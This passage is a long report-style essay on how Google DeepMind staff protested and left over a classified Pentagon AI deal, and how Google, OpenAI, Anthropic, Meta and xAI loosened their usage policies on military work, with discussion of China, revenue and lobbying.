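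When news of the likely agreement leaked in April, close to 600 Google employees signed an open letter against it. They came from DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions, and more than 20 directors and vice presidents signed under their own names, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal*. The signatories argued that Google could be sure of avoiding harm only if it rejected all classified work. The number of signatures later rose to about 1,000.

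Google signed anyway in late April. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Publicly, a spokesperson said that Google was one of several AI laboratories providing services for national security, and that it agreed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The company described the agreement as an amendment to an existing contract. Turner learned of the deal from a Signal group at 11:45 p.m. Another DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues still did not know about it because Google had never clearly told them.

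Several people then left over the agreement. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, sent colleagues a farewell letter on 18 May. He called himself a pacifist and wrote that top managers had decided the matter without debate. As an Austrian academic, he also feared that the government might use Google's products against people like him, according to Mint's *Google promised never to build AI weapons*. Turner left on 9 June.

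Two more researchers, Andreas Kirsch (Mint, *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*) and Sofia Liguori, left DeepMind in October. Liguori, a research engineer in London, had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. Project Nimbus first made her doubt the company. She stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, using up sick leave and holiday. Many AI researchers who quit in 2026 feared that AI might one day turn on humanity, but Liguori objected to what Google was already selling, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She told colleagues in her resignation letter that racing to deploy AI agents in the present political climate would do more harm than good.

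Liguori also published DeepMind's employment agreement for researchers, which barred them for life from criticizing the company. She said she had found no other frontier AI developer with so strict a clause. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that after the publicity, DeepMind began considering amending existing contracts to change the clause. If it does, former employees will be able to speak more freely about military work, which would make that work harder to keep secret.

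Some protesters lost their jobs. At DeepMind's London offices, one AI engineer handed out flyers accusing Google of providing military AI to forces committing genocide. He brought a legal case in May claiming that Google then dismissed him unfairly, as Booth (2026) reported in The Guardian.

### Why Google gave way in 2018 and not in 2026

The size of Google's contracts explains little about the protests. Its Maven contract was worth about $9 million by the usual estimate, and its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million. Each is less than 0.1% of Alphabet's annual revenue.

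By 2026, refusing defense work carried a much larger penalty than it had during Project Maven. When Google left Maven, the Pentagon found another supplier and did nothing to punish the company. By April 2026, the government had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered defense contractors to stop using its products. Google sells cloud services to many companies, some of which have defense contracts, so employees who asked it to refuse the any-lawful-use clause were asking it to risk much more than the contract. Nolan reports that Google could cite these legal and business risks, which are probably its best argument. They don't explain why employee protests failed in 2024, though, when the government had not yet treated any company this way.

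Participation was also lower in 2026. The Maven signers made up nearly 5% of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees in spring 2018, while the 1,000 signers in 2026 made up about 0.5% of roughly 190,000. Still, about 5% of DeepMind's staff signed the 2024 letter, and it changed nothing. The share of staff who sign is a poor guide to the outcome unless managers also believe that many signers will leave. Only about a dozen employees are known to have left in 2018, and a handful in 2026.

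Laura Nolan, a former Google engineer who resigned over Maven, thinks that layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened tech workers everywhere. She said companies want to move money into AI and think it may replace engineers. Her explanation is plausible for programmers in Google's cloud business but fits DeepMind less well, because the researchers best placed to slow Gemini down were never those most threatened by layoffs. Employees who spoke to Steinhorn said that DeepMind has not had layoffs in years and that its managers worry about losing people.

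Secrecy probably did more to keep the numbers down. The Maven protest began on an internal mailing list. Google later closed many of those lists and its internal social network, and Laura Nolan says it is now harder to organize there. But secrecy can't explain the whole failure. In 2018 employees learned of the contract months after Google began the work and still got the company out of it. In 2026 hundreds knew enough to protest before Google signed.

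The Pentagon had alternatives to Google both times, since Palantir was ready to take over Maven. But by April 2026 OpenAI and xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, so Google did not have to defend its decision alone. Employees who objected also had fewer alternative employers. Even Anthropic, the one frontier AI developer to refuse the clause, had been supplying US defense and intelligence agencies since 2024. Turner has not joined another AI company.

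Turner, by contrast, believes that Dean alone could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign. He guesses that Dean never made the threat, because otherwise the contract would contain at least some binding limits. This reasoning is circular because it assumes that a threat would have worked. Dean has not said what he told Google in private. Still, Turner found no binding limits in the contract, despite protest by senior people that included a brief signed by the company's chief scientist.

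The most likely explanation is that Google's leaders had made up their minds. In 2018 they were not yet committed to military AI, and a petition with a few thousand signatures could decide the matter. By 2026 they had withdrawn the pledge on weapons and were openly defending the work, and the government had shown what it might do to a company that refused. Staff would have needed to put much more pressure on them than in 2018, but they applied less.

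### The union drive

DeepMind employees in London are now trying to put more pressure on Google by organizing a union. In May 2026 they asked the company to recognize the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, a general union, on behalf of about 1,000 staff. Of the CWU members at DeepMind who voted, 98% backed the request. Only union members took part, and Google pointed out that staff as a whole had not voted.

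The organizers want Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI and to restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also want an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse a project on moral grounds. In case Google ignores them, they have discussed "research strikes", in which staff would stop work that might significantly improve Gemini and other core products, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Such a strike would target what Google values most in DeepMind, and managers would struggle to detect it at first because research often fails to produce improvements anyway.

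Google turned down the request for voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public workplace mediation service. The talks concern bargaining over pay, hours and holiday, which does not extend to business strategy or corporate governance, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*. DeepMind has since made the same argument to the organizers. A recognized union therefore could not legally force Google to bargain over the Pentagon contract. It could give staff a protected way to organize, which they have lacked since the mailing lists closed, and it could press for a right to refuse projects if Google agreed to discuss it.

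Interest in unions has spread beyond DeepMind. In November Google gave another British union, Prospect, access to its employees across the UK, according to *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026). At the start of December, DeepMind's ballot on union recognition, which would cover about 1,200 people, had not yet been held. Recognition requires more votes for than against, and the organizers hope over half the office will take part. Liguori, who worked on the campaign before she resigned, says they are not close to a strike.

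## How the companies rewrote their rules on military work

On 7 June 2018, a few days after telling its staff that it would leave Project Maven, Google made the pledge that DeepMind's organizers want it to restore. It removed the pledge in February 2025. By then OpenAI had dropped its ban on military work, and Anthropic and Meta had made exceptions for parts of the US government. The companies gave these changes little publicity, and comparing the old wording with the new shows most clearly what each change allowed.

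### What Google ruled out in 2018

In *AI at Google*, Google set out seven objectives for its AI, such as avoiding unfair bias, and then named four kinds of application that it would not "design or deploy":

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, except where the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks"
- weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to help directly in injuring them
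- surveillance technologies "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose breaks widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Google's weapons rule was the firmest because it excluded every product it covered, however useful. The surveillance rule depended on norms that Google did not name.

Even the weapons rule had a gap, because it depended on a technology's principal purpose. The principal purpose of software that finds vehicles in drone footage is to find vehicles, even if an officer later uses the result to choose a target. Google had always described its Maven work as non-offensive, so the rule might have allowed Maven, although the protest against Maven had led to the rule.

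Google also said it would keep working with the armed forces in "many other areas", including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The company thus ruled out certain products but not the Pentagon as a customer. It added that it would consider whether it was selling a general-purpose tool or building a custom one, a distinction that suited its cloud business.

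### Defense work under the pledge

In October 2018 Google pulled out of the competition for JEDI, the Pentagon cloud contract that Microsoft later won. Google said it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles, and that it lacked government certifications that parts of the contract required. Since the Pentagon planned to choose a single winner, the missing certifications might have kept Google out anyway, so the episode is weak evidence that the principles alone lost it the business.

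Three years later Google was seeking work from the Pentagon again. A letter from Senator Markey's office cites a November 2021 Wired article headlined "3 Years After the Project Maven Uproar, Google Cozies to the Pentagon". In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle for the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the contract that replaced JEDI, with a shared ceiling of $9 billion. The four companies compete for individual orders under it.

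None of this required Google to change its 2018 rules. Storage and computing power aren't weapons, and Google could argue that a customer running its own software on a rented server is the one deploying it. That argument was harder to make for Project Nimbus, an Israeli government contract that Google staff protested, because it included AI services as well as servers. The 2018 rules could not settle the dispute because they did not specify who "deploys" a general-purpose model that a ministry rents.

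### The test that replaced Google's exclusions

Google deleted the list of four exclusions on 4 February 2025. It explained itself in *Responsible AI*, a blog post by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. The post announces new principles but does not mention that the pledges on weapons and surveillance were removed. When the news agency AFP asked about the pledges, a spokesperson referred the reporter to the same post, according to Fortune (2025).

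Hassabis and Manyika gave several reasons. AI had grown from a niche research topic into something as pervasive as mobile phones, and bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had since published common frameworks for it. Those are reasons to revise an old document, but only their geopolitical argument bears on weapons in particular. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should build AI that "supports national security".

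Google said it would evaluate each project instead of applying the exclusions. Under its new rules, the work must stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and its benefits must substantially outweigh its risks. Google also said it would consider whether a project needs custom research or relies on widely available technology.

Much of Google's February 2025 policy comes from its 2018 principles. The company had compared benefits and risks for only one of its four restricted categories, and now does so for everything. The commitment to international law and human rights remains in a softer form. Google dropped only the bans on weapons and surveillance without a replacement. International law restricts how armies fight and forbids some weapons, but most weapons are legal, so that commitment doesn't replace the old weapons ban. In 2024, Google's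 rules prohibited it from building a tool for selecting people to attack, whatever the tool's merits. Since February 2025, Google can build one if its own assessment favors it, and it has not committed to publishing such assessments.

In the full text of its 2025 *AI Principles*, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". Google had also promised "appropriate human direction and control" in 2018, but those principles included a flat ban as well. Without the ban, the limits depend on what counts as "appropriate". Senator Markey's office complained to Google that the new language was vague. Google used the word again in April 2026 when it defended its classified agreement with the Pentagon. Google (2026) still described the 2025 principles as its guide.

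### OpenAI drops "military and warfare"

OpenAI's old rule went further than Google's, because it appeared to exclude military work altogether. Until 10 January 2024 its usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI then rewrote the page without announcing the change. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) made it widely known. The new policy dropped the words "military and warfare" and told users not to "harm yourself or others", with "develop or use weapons" as an example.

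OpenAI said it wanted a clearer policy. It was already working with DARPA on tools to secure open-source software used in critical infrastructure, and a spokesperson told Army Technology that it was unclear whether the ban on "military" uses covered such projects. The company had a point. The old policy listed "military and warfare" as a kind of physically dangerous activity, which leaves it unclear whether a naval hospital could have used ChatGPT to write its staff rota. But a sentence permitting defensive cybersecurity would have settled the question about the DARPA work. Deleting the ban also allowed other military work, such as logistics, procurement, intelligence analysis and planning.

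OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that no one, including militaries, could use the company's technology to develop or use weapons, injure others or destroy property. Felix would not say whether the rule against harm covered all military use.

Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems who had written with OpenAI researchers about the military risks of language models, thought the new policy put legality ahead of safety. She pointed out that much weapons development is lawful. Lucy Suchman, who had helped write the critique of DARPA's Strategic Computing program forty years earlier, expected the narrower wording to let OpenAI support military operations as long as it avoided weapons "narrowly defined". She thought it disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command systems around it.

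The old ban had not been strong in practice. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it meant to enforce the ban, and US military personnel already seemed to be using customized versions of ChatGPT for paperwork.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American company that makes drones, sensors and counter-drone systems. OpenAI's models were to use data Anduril had gathered to help detect and assess drones approaching US forces and help operators respond in time. The two companies presented the project as protection for soldiers, understandably, since a drone has no crew and shooting one down may save the people below.

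The project is harder to reconcile with the policy as Felix had described it eleven months earlier. Bringing down a drone destroys property, and most people would call a device that does so a weapon. OpenAI could reply that its models only recognize the drone and that other equipment stops it, but Suchman had objected to that separation in advance. OpenAI did not need to edit its policy again to take the work, which suggests how much the January wording allowed.

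### Anthropic's exception for governments

Anthropic never banned military customers as such, but its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited everyone from using Claude to "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons". It also listed "battlefield management applications" among the forms of tracking and surveillance prohibited for businesses. The policy made no exception for governments, so as written it applied equally to militaries.

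In June 2024 Anthropic added a paragraph to its *Usage Policy* (2024). The paragraph allows it to sign contracts with certain government customers that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities", if it judges the contract's limits and the safeguards adequate. The exact date of the change is unclear because Anthropic's archive holds two copies of the policy, both marked as effective on 6 June 2024. They list the same prohibitions, but only one includes the new paragraph. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists a further version that took effect on 26 June, so Anthropic probably added the paragraph then, and the archived copy that includes it carries the wrong date.

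The weapons clause also changed that month. By 6 June it still forbade users to "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute" weapons, but no longer to "utilize" them. Anthropic had removed its plainest statement that Claude must not help anyone use a weapon, though other clauses still banned facilitating violence and kept the wording on battlefield management.

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page dated 16 March, explains the purpose of the government paragraph and gives the example of foreign intelligence analysis by "carefully selected government entities". All other restrictions remain, including those on "the design or use of weapons", domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. Before agreeing to an exception, Anthropic considers whether the model suits the task, the agency's legal authority, its willingness to keep talking to the company, the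 safeguards in place, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency has. OpenAI and Google published nothing this specific when they changed their rules.

But the page does not match what Anthropic has said elsewhere. In his public letter of February 2026, Dario Amodei listed operational planning and cyber operations among the Pentagon's uses of Claude. Planning an operation is not foreign intelligence analysis, and whether a military cyber operation counts as "malicious" depends largely on which side is judging it. The page also limits exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2 on Anthropic's scale of how dangerous a model could be, but the company had been releasing its strongest models under the stricter Level 3 since May 2025. Anthropic may have left an outdated page up, but anyone who relied on it would have badly underestimated what the military was doing with Claude.

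The newest version moves the other way. Under the previous clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, users could not "produce, modify, design, or illegally acquire" weapons. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in effect since 12 November, also prohibits testing weapons, arming drones, and developing software for operating weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". Anthropic calls most of the changes clarifications in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) and says it drew on misuse it had seen over the past year, including in weapons development. This change is more than a clarification, because the policy now covers the operation of weapons, which the 2024 clause had stopped mentioning.

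The paragraph on governments remains unchanged. An engineer at a startup who asks Claude to write fire control software therefore breaks the policy, while a defense ministry might not, depending on a contract that the public cannot read. Anthropic also now states that its rules concern how people use its products and do not "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business".

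Anthropic's rules on policing have changed in the same direction. In 2023 it banned "any law enforcement application" apart from office work, the search for missing persons and some similar analysis. As of 2026, it bans applications that impair people's liberty or rights, and a list of specific acts, such as suggesting whom to arrest. Some of the new prohibitions are stricter than the old ones, but police forces are no longer excluded as customers.

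### Meta and xAI

Meta lets people download its Llama language models and run them on their own computers. Llama's acceptable use policy forbade use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024 Meta announced an exception for US agencies working on defense and national security and for their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. It left the ban in the policy for everyone else. The exception also covers Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in September 2025 Meta extended it to more allies, including France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and to NATO and EU institutions.

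Meta had almost no way to enforce its ban on everyone else. Days before the first announcement, the press reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older Llama model. Once someone has downloaded a model, Meta can't switch it off or see how they use it. Meta's decision therefore mattered most to officials and contractors, who care whether a license permits what they do.

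xAI had no military ban to remove. Its public acceptable use policy of early 2025 gives users wide freedom provided that they obey the law and don't harm people, and it singles out weapons of mass destruction as forbidden. It has no clause on armed forces or on conventional weapons, so a military customer faces little in it beyond the law and a general rule against harm.

### From banning customers to banning acts

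| Company | Date of change | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2024 | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | Do not "harm yourself or others", for example by using the service to "develop or use weapons" |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | No exception for governments | Contracts may "tailor use restrictions" for certain government customers |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | Do not "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons" | Do not "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute weapons" |
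| Meta | November 2024 | No "military, warfare" use of Llama | Same text, with an announced exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, also extended to allies |
| Google | February 2025 | No weapons; no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Do not "produce, modify, design, or illegally acquire" weapons | Also bans software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement"; the exception for governments stays |
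| xAI | No change | No rule on military customers | No rule on military customers |

OpenAI made the clearest shift from banning military use to banning specific acts. Meta kept its ban on military use but exempted the United States and a number of its allies. Google had banned specific products from the start, and it later replaced a ban with a rule that relies on its own judgment.

There is a good argument for banning specific uses instead of military customers. A ban on military customers would stop an army from using a chatbot to translate a flood warning, but it would not stop a private company from using the chatbot to track its critics. If the worry is surveillance or killing, it makes sense to ban those uses for everyone.

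Outsiders can seldom see what military users do with a model. In 2023, a public notice that an Army command had bought access to ChatGPT would have been enough for a reporter to ask OpenAI why it was breaking its own policy. A year later, the reporter would also have needed to know what the soldiers typed and whether any of it amounted to using a weapon. To check whether Google is following its policy now, the reporter would need the company's internal weighing of benefits against risks. For Anthropic, the reporter would need the contract. On a classified network, the developer may know no more than the reporter does. Anthropic now reserves the right to act when it suspects a violation, and Rijo notes that it previously had to learn of one. But it can hardly suspect a violation in prompts it never sees.

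OpenAI's silence in 2023 suggests that the old rules were not reliably enforced either. But they gave outsiders an easy way to show that a company had broken them. Maven's critics had relied on something similar in 2018, when the contract's existence was enough to cause a scandal.

Even changes to the public wording take some work to follow. OpenAI did not announce its edit, Google's announcement left out the important change, and Anthropic's archive gives two different texts the same date. Independent trackers such as ConductAtlas now offer alerts when a company changes its terms, but they cannot detect a government contract that overrides those terms.

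## Why the companies turned to defense work, and how they argued for it

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all loosened their rules on military work between January 2024 and February 2025. Their leaders have mostly explained the change by citing China and the needs of democracies. Other possible causes are the war in Ukraine, new policy in Washington, money, rivalry among the companies and the influence of people hired from government. Several of these could have contributed, but the dates and sums of money involved show that some mattered much less than others.

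### Which causes fit the dates

The war in Ukraine may have made arms work more respectable among engineers, but it can't explain why the companies' rules changed when they did. Russia invaded in February 2022, and drones soon became central to the fighting. But OpenAI kept its ban on "military and warfare" for almost two more years, and in 2023 Anthropic published a rule against helping anyone use weapons. OpenAI did not mention Ukraine when it set out its approach to national security in October 2024. Amodei did call the defense of Ukraine an especially high priority in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

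President Biden signed the first national security memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024. It encouraged agencies to use AI to keep an edge over foreign adversaries, while stressing safety, according to The Hill's *OpenAI outlines national security approach*. OpenAI had dropped its ban nine months earlier, and Anthropic had written its exception for governments in June. The memorandum could still have hastened Meta's exception, announced in November, and OpenAI's partnership with Anduril, announced in December. In a statement on the day of the memorandum, OpenAI (2024) welcomed the prospect of more national security work and disclosed that it had already spent several months designing a process to vet such work.

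Of the four companies, only Google changed its rules after Donald Trump took office, and it did so fifteen days later. The new administration had more effect on how the companies talked. In its October 2024 statement, OpenAI named no rival country and cited "freedom, fairness, and respect for human rights". It opened its next major submission, in March 2025, with a line from a Trump executive order about America's "global dominance" and warned repeatedly about the Chinese Communist Party. Between the two, Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, called the new administration "incredibly accessible", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*.

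Rivalry with China predates all of the rule changes. Washington began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In July 2024 Altman called on the United States to make sure that "democratic AI" would beat the authoritarian kind (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). Washington was most alarmed in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at lower cost. That was too late to influence any of the companies except Google. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that Anthropic had regarded DeepSeek as China's most capable AI company for over a year before the public noticed it.

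China therefore gave the companies a reason to do defense work throughout the period, but they already had that reason in 2022, so it doesn't explain why they changed in 2024. Competition among the companies helps explain the timing. Once one company sold to the military, the others could no longer keep the technology out of war by abstaining, and they lost business if they tried. Anthropic reached classified networks first. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company had stayed out of classified work because its safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI signed the agreement in February 2026, on the day the government cut Anthropic off. It said it wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and the AI companies and had asked the department to offer them all the same terms. It also claimed that its deal had more guardrails than Anthropic's.

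### What defense work was worth

The Pentagon agreements of July 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million for each company. That looks small compared with most of the companies' revenue that year.

| Company | Revenue in 2025 | $200 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | About $400 billion for the year | 0.05% |
| OpenAI | About $10 billion a year, at the pace of June | 2% |
| Anthropic | Over $5 billion a year, at the pace of August | Under 4% |
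| xAI | About $500 million, forecast for the year | 40% |

A contract's ceiling is the most the government may spend, and actual payments can be far lower. Current defense revenue is a weak explanation for why Google, OpenAI and Anthropic turned to defense work. It is a better explanation for xAI, but xAI had no military ban to give up. Expected revenue is harder to dismiss because the defense budget is so large. Trump has asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for defense in the 2027 fiscal year, according to Defense Daily.

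The government could offer OpenAI things worth far more than a contract. Lehane (2025) told the White House in October 2025 that Stargate, OpenAI's network of data centers, would require more than $400 billion of investment over three years, about 2,000 times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. The data centers need chips, electricity, transmission lines and permits, and federal agencies influence the supply of all of them. OpenAI had already praised Biden's memorandum in October 2024 for recognizing the importance of chips, power and data centers.

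There is no public evidence that any official made this help conditional on defense work. The companies still had an obvious interest in being useful to the government, and by 2024 they knew roughly how much computing their next models would need. As a financial motive, wanting this help explains the turn to defense work better than contract revenue does, at least for OpenAI. It fits Google less well because Alphabet can pay for its own data centers. It also fits Anthropic less well because the company has spent much of its effort in Washington on a policy that its own suppliers dislike.

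### Conviction and recruitment

A company's stated beliefs are most credible when acting on them costs it money. Amodei says Anthropic gave up "several hundred million dollars" in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, more than its Pentagon agreement could have earned it. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that he has also attacked Nvidia's sale of advanced chips to China, even though Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic.

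But Anthropic has published no breakdown of the lost revenue, and both positions also hurt its Chinese competitors. The timing of Amodei's belief is also hard to check. He told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that he had long thought America must stay ahead of China but was only now talking about it. His long essays on the subject began in October 2024, after Anthropic had started supplying US agencies. Anthropic gave stronger evidence of conviction in 2026, when it lost its Pentagon business rather than drop two use limits, although this shows conviction about restraint, not about arming democracies.

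OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, to its board in June 2024, five months after it dropped its ban on military use. Caroline Zier, who now leads its national security strategy projects, was deputy chief of staff to the defense secretary. In November 2026 she advised caution in any AI talks with China, urging American negotiators to consider what they would get in return for the information they shared, according to Broadband Breakfast. OpenAI also brought in David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, to help write its 2026 principles.

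Anthropic has publicly recruited fewer former Pentagon officials, but it has close ties to the same circles. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*, Amodei wrote a newspaper article on chip controls with Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser. In June 2026 Amodei thanked Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, and Jason Matheny, who once ran the research agency of the US intelligence services, for comments on an essay. Anthropic has since named another commenter, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, its first chief global affairs officer.

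The best-known of these appointments came after the first rule changes, so the companies seem to have decided to work with the government before hiring people who knew how. Those people may well have affected what happened next. By October 2024, OpenAI had a national security team that reviewed each proposed use, and such a team has reason to find uses it can approve.

### OpenAI and "democratic AI"

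OpenAI has appealed to democracy when addressing governments since 2024, but what it meant by the word and what it wanted in return have changed. In a July 2024 article, Altman asked Washington for better cybersecurity, investment in infrastructure and new forms of international governance, according to GZERO Media (2024). In a statement that October, OpenAI asked for almost nothing. It said democracies should lead in AI and listed modest uses such as logistics, translation and research on reducing civilian harm.

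The March 2025 submission was a different kind of document. The White House had asked the public for ideas for its AI Action Plan, and Lehane (2025) sent 15 pages. He defined democratic AI by three principles: free competition, freedom for developers and users within common technical standards, and a rule against governments using AI to "amass power and control their citizens" or to coerce other states. To help this kind of AI prevail over China's, he asked the government to:

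- shield AI companies that voluntarily work with federal testers from state laws on the safety of frontier models
- keep chips and models from China while removing limits on exports to friendly countries
- preserve the right to train models on copyrighted work
- speed up permits and support data centers with loans, tax credits and guaranteed purchases
- pay for special models trained on classified data, and grant AI companies facility clearances faster

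Only the last item directly concerns the military. Lehane had in mind tasks with no commercial market, such as classified nuclear work or analyzing satellite imagery. He used his strongest language for the copyright request, even though it had the least to do with democracy. He wrote that if Chinese developers could use all data and American ones could not, the race would be "effectively over". Meyer's (2025) report in Fortune carried the blunt headline *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*.

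Lehane's third principle is also hard to reconcile with defense work, because armed forces exist partly to threaten other states. He did not explain how a developer could follow it while supplying the Pentagon.

OpenAI described the goal of its program for selling to other countries as a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI". As part of the deal, partner governments would invest in Stargate sites in America. This definition of democratic AI depended more on where a model came from than on how its users behaved.

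Lehane's October 2025 letter to the White House was mostly about electricity. China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, and the United States had added 51. He asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year, along with tax credits for data centers, federal loans and a reserve of raw materials. For the military, he proposed a "Classified Stargate", in which private investors and the government would build secure data centers to relieve a shortage of AI chips on classified networks. He also asked the Pentagon to simplify its security reviews.

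In July 2026, OpenAI published principles for national security partnerships that dropped the phrase "democratic AI" and named no rival state. OpenAI argued that elected governments should choose how to use AI, within the law, and can do so only if they have access to it and understand it. It also argued that powerful AI threatens the checks on any government that has it, so it promised to help courts, auditors and lawmakers supervise the agencies it sells to.

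The companies' requests changed along with their arguments. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) backs legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, including domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In a follow-up the next month, OpenAI argued that overseers need AI of their own because they can't use paper-era methods to review systems that work at machine speed. OpenAI may be right, and it would also gain customers if overseers adopted AI.

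In the 2026 text, OpenAI concedes more openly than in the earlier ones that some important partners of the United States may not fit a framework based on democracy. It says that strategic alignment may count in their favor but is not decisive. It also declines to rule out offensive military operations, which it had hardly discussed in October 2024.

### Anthropic's case for a lead over China

Anthropic has made narrower requests of governments and argued for them more fully. Its strategy centers on keeping advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Amodei set out the reasoning in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released R1 and two days after Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% in reaction.

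Amodei began by observing that models steadily improve as companies use more computing power to train them. Better methods cut the cost of reaching any given level, he guessed by about fourfold a year, but companies put the savings into training smarter models, so total spending keeps rising. On this view, a cheap Chinese model was an expected result of falling costs and did not make chips less important. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027.

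He thought China could not make that many good chips itself by then, and that smugglers could hide about $1 billion of trade but not $100 billion. Well-enforced controls would therefore decide whether only the United States and its allies had such AI, at least for a while, or whether China had it too. If China had it too, it might put more of its talent and money into military uses and take a commanding lead. Because AI can help build better AI, even a short lead might become a lasting one.

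The prediction about loopholes has proved the least accurate. Amodei wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek's chips showed the controls were working and adapting. By May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that smuggling and other gaps had kept Chinese companies close behind. It cites criminal charges against three people accused of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers. American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. Amodei had told ChinaTalk a year earlier that remote use worried him less, because the owner of a data center can cut off access at once.

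In the May paper, Anthropic asked Congress and the administration to close these gaps in the controls and fund enforcement. It also asked them to act against "distillation attacks", in which a developer uses fake accounts to collect a rival model's answers and trains its own model on them, and to promote exports of American AI. Anthropic estimated that the measures on controls and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, compared with "at least several months" when it wrote.

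In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that democracies need AI in their armed forces and intelligence services, a step that chip controls alone don't require. He fears that AI could let a dictatorship repress its people without human enforcers and conquer countries that lack comparable AI, and he thinks only similar AI could resist it. He wrote that democracies should use AI for defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He also ranked democratic governments second on his list of actors who might misuse AI to take power, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies like his own.

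In June 2026, after the Pentagon had banned his company, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which kept the strategy and asked for more safeguards at home. He called for a coalition of democracies that would share chips among members, deny them to adversaries, and pool AI-powered drones, cyberdefense and intelligence. He urged Congress to pass two pending bills to tighten chip controls. He also wanted it to forbid the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, stop agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk for surveillance, and let the government block the release of dangerous models.

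### Lobbying

Both companies now spend millions of dollars a year putting these requests to Congress and the administration.

| Federal lobbying | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.76 million | Nearly $3 million | $2.22 million in the first half |
| Anthropic | About $0.7 million | $3.1 million | $3.53 million in the first half |
| Nvidia | $0.64 million | $4.9 million | $1.25 million in the second quarter |

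Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* gives most of the 2025 lobbying totals for the two AI companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* gives the figures for the second quarter of 2026, when the two companies together spent a record $3.17 million.

They still spend less on lobbying than the largest technology companies. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Alphabet and Meta employed 174 of them. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, found that dozens of startups that sell AI to the military together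 spent over $10 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, up more than 60% in a year, while the lobbying budgets of Lockheed Martin and other traditional contractors barely grew.

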